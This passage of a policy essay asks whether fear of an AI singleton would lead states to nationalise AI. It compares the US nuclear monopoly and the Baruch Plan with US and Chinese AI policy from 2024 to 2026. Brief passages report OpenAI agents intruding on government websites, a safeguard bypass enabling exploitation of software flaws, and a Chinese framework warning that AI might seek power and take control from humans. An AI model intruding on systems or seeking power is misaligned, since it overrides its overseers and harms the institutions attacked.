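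Secrecy did not keep the technology from the Soviet Union. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who came to the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed information to Moscow. The US government also released some information itself when it published the Smyth Report in August 1945, a semi-technical account of how the bomb worked and how it was developed. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, supported publication because he wanted to justify the cost and set limits on what people could discuss in public. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies.

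### What the Baruch Plan offered

While Congress debated the Act, the State Department was working on a plan to give up the monopoly. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its leading adviser, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb, and would spread the plants among several countries so that no state would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

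The committee chose ownership because it thought inspection would not be enough. According to a 1946 official paper in the U.S. State Department's published records, any nation that produced atomic energy for industry would be a short step from a bomb, and nobody had yet found a realistic way to inspect such production. If the Authority alone could run dangerous plants, any such plant run by a nation would break the rules, and inspectors would not have to work out its purpose.

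Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry and added automatic punishment for violations. The earlier version had relied on openness and cooperation between the two powers, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, Baruch argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. There would be no time for a long debate, so he wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect violators.

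Only the Authority would have been allowed to research atomic explosives, and Baruch wanted it to know more about atomic energy than any government so that it could recognise misuse. It would have had some of the powers of a singleton in this one field, but no army to enforce its rules.

Baruch left the exact stages to later negotiation, but his speech implied roughly this order:

| Stage | What the Soviet Union would give up | What the United States would give up |
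|---|---|---|
| At the start | Information about its uranium and thorium | Enough information to explain its proposals |
| As the Authority took over | Control of dangerous plants, and the right to keep inspectors out | Control of dangerous plants, and more technical information |
| Once the whole system worked | Nothing more, since it had no bombs | Its bombs, bomb-making and remaining know-how |

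The United States could have abandoned the Baruch Plan halfway, keeping its bombs and knowing more about where to find Soviet targets. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that Washington wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to commit itself.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The Security Council veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. This would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step because neither could rely on the other's promises about later steps.

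### Why the Soviet Union refused

Much of the public argument was about the veto. Delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause unrealistic, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The veto probably mattered less than either side claimed because, as Wallace pointed out, if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war against it whatever the Security Council decided.

Soviet leaders had stronger reasons to refuse. Inspectors could have found targets for an American attack, and foreigners with free access might have weakened the regime. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, so the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn expected the United States to control any international authority in practice. If he was right, a Soviet Union that accepted would have promised never to challenge an American monopoly that it could otherwise have ended.

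Stalin may not have wanted any agreement, whatever its terms. He committed himself to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that he did not appear to fear atomic weapons or an arms race very much. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think a deal was possible or desirable.

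American sincerity is also doubtful. Baruch and his advisers wanted only a deal that required no substantial compromise, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. When the commission voted that December, ten members supported the plan, but the Soviet and Polish abstentions ended any real chance of agreement.

Some officials were still considering restraint in October 1946. In *Tolman on the immediate cessation of bomb manufacture* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein discusses a secret analysis from that month, in which Richard Tolman examined whether the United States should stop making bombs. Tolman warned that stopping with great publicity and later starting again would seriously damage international relations. Wellerstein adds that within a few years, hardly anyone with influence could have suggested stopping.

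### Calls for threats and preventive war

The generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay were among those who wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed by the United States. The political scientist James Burnham preferred to start with subversion and bomb Soviet military targets if that failed.

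The best-known advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War. He believed that only a world government with a monopoly on major weapons could prevent a nuclear war, so he openly wanted something close to a singleton. In a September 1945 letter, he wrote that only an American war on Russia, followed by a world empire based on the atomic bomb, could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it. A month later he proposed that a confederation of states press the Soviet Union to join, and said a refusal would justify war.

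Scholars disagree about what to call Bertrand Russell's position. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes an unconditional call for war from a call for war if the Soviet Union rejected an ultimatum, and separates advocates who expected it to give in from those who did not. From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly supported an ultimatum and thought the Soviet Union would probably accept. By May 1948 he had lost this confidence, and wrote to Walter Marseille that communism "must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war.

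Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, rejects the label of preventive war because Russell proposed a threat meant to avoid war. The disagreement is partly over words, since both scholars accept that Russell wanted to threaten war under certain conditions. The Marseille letter is harder to defend as an attempt to keep the peace, because Russell expected the threat to fail. Russell later denied that he had supported preventive war, then told the BBC in 1959 that it was "entirely true" that he had and that he did not repent of it.

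Suppose Soviet acceptance of international control is worth 1, an immediate war 0.3, a lasting armed peace 0.8, and a later war between two nuclear powers 0. If an armed peace has a 90 per cent chance of lasting, waiting is worth 0.72, so threatening war is worthwhile only if the chance of Soviet acceptance is above 60 per cent. If the peace has only a 25 per cent chance of lasting, waiting is worth 0.2, and even the certainty of immediate war looks better. Russell's case therefore depended heavily on his pessimism about peace. In an answer to students in November 1948, he compared war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war afterwards, and submission. Perkins notes that Russell left out peaceful coexistence, which is roughly what happened.

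Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he thought other countries should invite the Soviet Union to join and go ahead without it if it refused. Russell's views also lost him support on the left. In November 1950, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn its own president for them, as Bone recounts in *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51*.

### Why Washington did not attack

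The United States had few bombs. On 10 August 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Groves reported in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* that one more might be ready in about a week. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, there were 13 by the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. The total passed 100 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended. The air force also had trouble assembling and delivering the bombs, and knew too little about Soviet atomic facilities to choose its targets.

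The Soviet army could have struck back in Europe. After demobilisation it still had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers had about 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in western Europe, excluding Britain. American planners expected the Soviet Union to overrun much of Europe and parts of Asia and hold them for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that such a war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or millions of people in allied countries, and tens of thousands of American troops, though they admit these estimates are crude.

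The American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home. Some officials also thought that starting a war would violate American principles, and many believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union without one. How much the moral objection mattered is hard to know, because there were also military and political arguments against war. Its influence would have been easier to judge if the United States had been able to win easily.

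Officials also thought they had plenty of time. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Groves said in 1948 that Soviet industry "uses axle grease where we use fine lubricating oils", and some policymakers were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had already warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

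This mistake may have helped keep the peace. Zaidi and Dafoe think an attack would have become a realistic option if officials had been more alarmed about the Soviet programme and had known where its facilities were. Public support for preventive war began to grow appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

### What the monopoly suggests about the four premises

The case strongly supports the idea that a leading state can take control of a decisive military technology at home, but it more weakly supports the claim that fear of a rival's dominance is the reason. That fear explains why the United States began the Manhattan Project, but the country already held the monopoly when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. Legislators wanted to protect a secret and an advantage, as well as to prevent anyone else from getting ahead.

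The monopoly also fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage in the strict sense, because the Soviet Union could have responded to an attack by invading western Europe. Bostrom's suggestion that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in the late 1940s is hard to reconcile with the US stockpile of 13 bombs in 1947. It is more plausible for 1949, when the monopoly was nearly over. The United States therefore did not need unusual restraint to avoid forming a singleton, and its conduct is a poor guide to what a state would do if it could disarm everyone else with little harm to itself.

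Officials recognised the bomb's importance but badly misjudged their rivals, overestimating Germany and underestimating the Soviet Union. The Soviet response fits the argument better. Stalin's government refused to accept a monopoly that it expected Americans to control, even through the United Nations, and one historian estimates that the Soviet bomb cost more than the American one. But Stalin may have wanted the bomb for power as well as safety.

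### How AI differs

Companies are developing AI, whereas governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology. When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, it did not have to compensate shareholders or persuade a private workforce to accept a new employer, so the Act is weak evidence of how easily a government could take over an AI company. Private development makes nationalisation less likely, but it may make milder forms of control more likely, because it gives officials a reason to fear the companies themselves. Truman had no such reason, since no American company could have threatened his government with its own bomb.

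Commercial value also makes full state control less likely. In the 1940s nobody knew whether atomic energy would ever make money, so a monopoly cost the economy little. When nuclear power began to look promising, Congress let companies own reactors under licence in 1954 and the fuel in 1964. AI already has paying customers in many industries, and much of the science is public, so a government that made it a state secret would give up far more than Truman did.

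A complete monopoly is also less likely for AI because it depends on chips rather than fissile material. The Atomic Energy Commission could own all the fissionable material in the country because hardly anyone else had a use for it, but a government could not own every chip. Shulman and Armstrong point out that AI research requires only skilled people and computers. Officials could still license or seize the largest data centres, but they should not assume that a scarce material will hold back a rival for long. The United States secretly tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and Groves thought the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use its own poor ore quickly, yet the American monopoly ended in 1949.

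States are more likely to take control of a technology if officials believe that developing it is dangerous. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. Shulman and Armstrong note that, because the scientists reached this conclusion, there is little historical evidence about whether leaders would delay a decisive weapon to avoid a catastrophe. Many researchers consider the danger from AI much more serious. But everyone could see from Hiroshima what a bomb could do, while the case that people could lose control of AI rests on arguments that a sceptical official can dismiss. A government that intervened for this reason would be acting out of fear of an accident, not of a rival's singleton.

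The possibility of a compounding lead makes state control much more likely, and it weakens the nuclear precedent more than any other difference. A nuclear power gains little from more bombs once it can reliably retaliate, so the Soviet Union could catch up in the way that mattered most without matching American industry. If American weapons research had instead sped up tenfold in July 1945, the United States would have had roughly the technology of 1985 by the first Soviet test, including missile submarines and missiles with several warheads each, while the Soviet Union had a single crude bomb. Shulman and Armstrong argue that an AI leader with this kind of advantage could keep its monopoly with much less spending and loss of life than the United States would have needed to keep its own. American planners were wrong by seven years about when their monopoly would end and still had time to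 adjust, but a government that made the same mistake about a rival's AI might not have that time.

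## What the United States and China have done since 2024

The American and Chinese governments have both intervened in AI many times since 2024. Their conduct is evidence about the argument's second premise, that governments would recognise the danger of a singleton in time, and about its conclusion, that fear of one would make them take control of AI development. An intervention supports the argument only if fear of a singleton explains it better than other possible motives do.

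### What each motive predicts

| Motive | What a government would do | What it would avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a foreign singleton | Keep the leading project secret, guard weights and chips, take command of the project, and slow rivals even at great cost | Selling useful chips to rivals |
| Military procurement | Buy AI on terms that let the armed forces use it freely | Losing access to the best suppliers |
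| Revenue and jobs | Take shares, tax profits and promote exports | Restricting sales |
| Cyberattacks and accidents | Test models, limit access to dangerous ones, and exchange warnings with rivals | Letting companies release anything they like |
| Industrial policy | Subsidise factories, protect national companies and keep skilled people at home | Depending on foreign suppliers |

Several motives can lead to the same measure. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that fear of a singleton drives a government's policy. The observer also thinks a government with this fear has a 90 per cent chance of banning chip exports to its rival, and one concerned only with ordinary military competition has a 60 per cent chance. If the government bans the exports, the observer should raise the 20 per cent estimate only to about 27 per cent.

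Suppose the government then allows its rival to buy some fairly advanced chips. If a frightened government has a 20 per cent chance of doing this and any other government has a 60 per cent chance, the estimate falls to about 11 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sale that a frightened government would rarely allow can be stronger evidence than a ban that many governments would impose.

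### Official talk of a race

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. It wanted officials to be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act.

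One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. His remark expresses fear of a rival's lead, though not necessarily a permanent one. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission gave little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. The commission could only advise, and even its plan would have paid the leading companies for their work without changing their ownership.

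Vice-President JD Vance came closer to describing a foreign singleton. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he wondered whether Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI if the United States paused development and China did not. He was arguing against a pause and did not suggest that the state should take over American companies.

Two months later, Trump introduced his AI Action Plan by calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan mainly proposed ways to help private companies, such as faster permits for data centres and fewer regulations. It also encouraged developers to publish open-weight models and sell American AI systems to allies. A government that thought the best AI systems could soon rule the world would be reluctant to spread them this way.

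Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it by executive order in November 2025. He told the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and use them to train scientific models and build AI agents that could test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to choose at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, and 270 days to show that the system could work on at least one of them. The stated aims were faster scientific discovery, energy supply, national security and victory in the race for technological dominance.

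The Genesis Mission gave officials better control over laboratories and data that the government already had, but not command of any company's models. In December 2025, 24 organisations agreed to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, all of which continued their own research. The Manhattan Project put work on the atomic bomb itself under the army, whereas the Genesis Mission mostly applies AI to other sciences. Its systems and partnerships could later become the basis of a state AGI project, but Trump did not order one.

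### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government came closest to commanding a leading AI company in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not lift its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers whose products might let an adversary sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that Anthropic endangered it.

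Hegseth chose the supply-chain label. He and Trump also ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). They banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Fear of a foreign singleton does not easily explain this choice. The Pentagon had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to the judges' order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). An official who feared that China would soon have an unbeatable lead would want more of Anthropic's best models and might have used the Defense Production Act to get them. Hegseth instead gave up a leading supplier and threatened its income. The National Security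 Agency, part of his department, has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model anyway.

The dispute fits military procurement better, since the Pentagon wanted a supplier to accept its terms. It also resembles fear of a domestic company, though on a small scale. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude so that it wouldn't perform national-security tasks. A company that could disable the military's tools at a critical moment would have real power over the state. But it would be far from able to prevent every threat to its own supremacy, and the government could protect itself by changing suppliers.

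The courts disagreed about the government's reasons as well as the law. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had acted illegally. She found that officials had no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and that they wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In her order, she called the government's evidence "slim".

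A separate case in Washington concerned a different procurement law. Three appeals judges refused to suspend the designation in April, and on 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one. The majority thought the law depended on what Anthropic did, not why, so they could accept that its intentions were noble and still rule against it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor who openly enforces its own restrictions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) still listed the case as ongoing.

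The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and it does not give the Pentagon any power to direct the company's research or change its models.

### An export order for particular models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner, even a foreign employee working in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

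The order looks much like one that a government afraid of a foreign singleton would issue. It kept a leading system from foreigners at a high cost to an American company, and could have slowed that company's research by shutting out some of the company's own staff. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Lutnick relied partly on a rule about technology that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

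The circumstances suggest, however, that the concern was cyberattacks. Amazon had reportedly told officials about a way around the safeguards that could let users find and exploit unknown software flaws. Two weeks after the order, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access. At the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials.

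Officials had shown that they could effectively shut down a model overnight. But licences only determined who could use models that Anthropic had already built, and the company could still train new ones.

The government had also given up a broader control, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025 under President Biden. It would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models as well as advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. If officials had mainly feared that China would copy a system capable of dominating the world, they would probably have kept the controls on weights, whatever they thought of the rest.

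### Shares in AI companies

Both the companies and the government proposed public shareholdings. In June 2026, Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies the government might take stakes in. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Anthropic was not taking part. In July, Altman suggested that other leading AI companies match the 5 per cent stake OpenAI had discussed, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026).

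Like Senator Sanders's bill for a half share, these plans were meant to spread the gains, a goal that does not depend on any theory about world domination. By October, the idea of public stakes had made little progress. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Trump told TIME he "might" do it.

The government's other investments make fear of a singleton an even less likely explanation. By December 2026 it had stakes in 41 companies, according to an analysis by the Cato Institute, a think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. These include a stake in a magnet maker and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel. Most of the money went to Intel, in which the government bought about 10 per cent for $8.9 billion in August 2025. Since the government also invests in steel and magnets, its investments in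 AI do not need a special explanation. But because Congress did not approve these investments, they show that an administration can quickly acquire shares in strategic companies if the companies agree.

Trump was also considering a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia by late November. White House officials told the news site Semafor to take the idea seriously, although Trump had not yet raised it with the company. He worried that the government might face claims of insider trading. According to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia did not need government aid. That is a sensible objection to a subsidy, but it would be irrelevant if the purpose were to control a company that might decide who ruled the world.

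Trump's other intervention at Nvidia is also hard to reconcile with fear of a Chinese singleton. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe company secrets had been compromised. The board brought him back less than two weeks later, reportedly under intense pressure from the White House. Trump said the country needed Huang to keep its lead over China. He may have been right, but a government very afraid of Chinese spying would have been more likely to send inspectors to Nvidia than to lobby for his return.

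### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to press reports, the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), said the accord effectively lets the industry police itself.

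The accord addresses careless or reckless development more than dominance. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* recounts that OpenAI's agents had intruded on an Australian government portal and several American government websites. Other laboratories had reported similar incidents. An auditor might help prevent more of them, but an auditor chosen under a voluntary agreement would be little protection against a company that meant to seize power, because the company could withdraw.

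The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) gives the order's title as "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". This makes official statements harder to interpret. Before the order, an official who spoke of superintelligence probably meant a system far more capable than any person, but the term may now refer to a chatbot that answers tax questions.

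On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. It is also to examine how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to hacks and other AI incidents.

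Trump said the task force would ensure that America continued to lead the world and protect the interests of all Americans. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". This is among the clearest recent official statements of fear about a rival's lead, but it does not show what he thinks the country in second place would lose, which could be export markets, a war, or all control over its future. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that security matters to Trump, and the other members' responsibilities suggest that he also had consumers and jobs in mind.

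The task force coordinates agencies and reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. It has no power to take over a company, and Trump has repeatedly said he does not want to restrain the industry. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen in November, he called AI almost entirely positive but said some negative aspects needed care. He opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle it, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

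Trump's refusal is evidence against the prediction that governments would take control, but not necessarily against the fear behind it. If he thinks state control would slow American companies, fear of China gives him a reason to leave them alone. Bessent made this connection explicit when he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models.

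### Chips for China

The sale of advanced chips to China is stronger evidence against the fear itself. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. By the measure used in export rules, the H200 has more than six times the performance of the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could get licences for. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case approval and gave the US government a share of the proceeds.

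If officials expected a short lead in AI to become decisive, they would consider these chip sales too dangerous to be worth any plausible share of Nvidia's revenue. If research ran at ten times its ordinary pace, each month the chips cut from the American lead would remove ten months of ordinary progress from the eventual gap in technology.

There is a strategic case for selling some chips, though. In July 2025, when the H20 was the best chip the United States offered China, Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese chipmakers would then have fewer customers and might develop more slowly. He added that the United States would hold back its three best products. By November 2026, Bessent was describing the H200 as Nvidia's second-tier chip, so the government had become more willing to sell. The argument depends on the competition being long,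 because China's dependence on American chips would matter little if one country could win permanently within a few years.

In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. The effect on the American lead may therefore be small, but Washington was still willing to sell a product that a government afraid of a Chinese singleton would probably withhold.

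But the government tightened its export controls on 16 November, as Trump was leaving for China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported a new rule aimed at data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies can rent computing power they could not buy. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The largest American data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips.

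Such a low limit could seriously restrict the training of advanced models. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos, which are commercially useful but hardly decisive. Most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences. These measures fit an effort to slow a rival's AI research.

They also fit ordinary military competition, and their timing had a more immediate cause. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Its stated aim was to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. Officials may still license H200s for China itself, so they are limiting Chinese access rather than trying to end it.

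### How China controls its industry

The Chinese state has bought small but influential stakes in technology companies. In 2021, a state-backed company acquired 1 per cent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's leading AI developers. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Officials can use such a stake to influence what the company publishes. The Communist Party has long been concerned with controlling what is published, and this concern has nothing to do with a foreign singleton.

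Other state investors are mainly supplying money. In January 2025, China set up a national fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, for the AI industry. Two months later, Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors backed by the city of Hangzhou. Chinese cities compete to attract promising companies, so these investments look more like industrial policy than an attempt to run one national project. The investments give officials information and influence, but there is no single chain of command when several cities hold stakes in competing companies.

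The limits on travel fit the argument better. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them to gain bargaining power. The confiscation of some DeepSeek employees' passports has a similar purpose. A government would restrict travel in this way if it were trying to keep a decisive technology from its rival, but also if it wanted to stop its best engineers from emigrating.

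China has also interfered in foreign deals. In January 2026, its Ministry of Commerce began reviewing whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. Through such a review, Beijing gains power over companies that have already left the country and warns others that moving may not free them from its control. Beijing was probably not trying to protect the secret of superintelligence, because Manus had built its product largely on other companies' models. It had more reason to worry that other start-ups would follow Manus abroad.

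Chinese developers also publish open-weight models that rank among the best in the world, and the government lets them. A state with the leading system would be unlikely to allow this if it hoped to form a singleton or feared someone else's. China's permission is weaker evidence against those motives because its developers are behind and lose less by publishing. Free models can also help Chinese companies win foreign users and reduce what American competitors can charge. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing once they took the lead, that would be much better evidence that it expected the technology to be decisive.

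Beijing's reluctance to buy H200s is more revealing, because a government that thought a rival might soon become unbeatable would want every useful chip it could get. Chinese officials have discouraged purchases of several Nvidia products, partly to support domestic chipmakers and partly because they suspect the chips can be secretly tracked or disabled. Fear of sabotage might explain some caution even in a desperate race. But accepting less computing power now for greater independence later makes most sense if Beijing expects the competition to last many years.

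### What Chinese leaders say about superintelligence

Official Chinese texts mostly describe AI as a means of economic growth. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called AI Plus, which covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It sets targets for AI agents and other smart products to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential uses by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The targets measure how widely people use AI, not who builds the most capable system.

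Xi Jinping gave a similar emphasis at a Politburo study session in April 2025, when he called for self-reliance in chips and basic software and for AI development to be strongly oriented towards applications. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) offers a theory of why a focus on applications could be a serious route to power. Ding argues that countries gain most from a general technology by spreading it through their economies, even if another country invents it. A leader who believed this would worry less if their country's best model were a few months behind.

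Some signs point to greater ambition in China. In April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. DeepSeek's founder has said he wants to build AGI, and the head of Alibaba said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Both are business leaders, but officials have not stopped them.

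*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) argues that China is pursuing AGI by a different route, embedding AI systems in industry and the physical world so that they learn from it. If this is right, a plan such as AI Plus could serve both economic growth and a search for more general intelligence, and Beijing may be interested in superintelligence even though it talks about factories and hospitals. This does not show that Chinese leaders expect the first superintelligence to give its owner permanent control of the world.

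Premier Li Qiang came closest to a public warning about dominance in July 2025, when he said AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He complained about unequal access to chips, skills and technology, and proposed an international organisation to encourage cooperation. China has an obvious interest in that proposal because it is subject to American export controls. He expressed nothing as strong as a fear of being permanently ruled by another state.

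Chinese officials have written more directly about loss of control. A safety framework published in September 2024 under the direction of the country's internet regulator warns that future AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI "always under human control", according to Veja's translation of a report by the state news agency Xinhua. A Chinese system could pose these dangers as well as an American one.

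Public documents are limited evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because they serve diplomatic purposes and a government that hoped to dominate the world through AI would not announce it. Chinese leaders could have privately made comments like Vance's about Chinese AI, since they face fewer questions from journalists and political opponents than American officials do. The public record does show that China has organised much of its industry around wide use, domestic supply and political control. It would probably want these things even if no AI system could create a singleton.

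### Talks between the two governments

Washington and Beijing began to discuss AI alongside trade in their formal talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026), a Xinhua report published by China Daily, described candid and constructive exchanges about AI during economic and trade consultations in September. After Trump and Xi met in Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents.

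The governments did not fully agree on what to call the talks. The White House said both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's statement called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, so its use of the term does not mean that the talks concern systems that could dominate the world.

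On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would help guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that the governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His comments suggest that he wanted Chinese systems to be safer. That would reduce the danger from accidents, but it would not reassure anyone who feared an obedient Chinese system more than an uncontrolled one.

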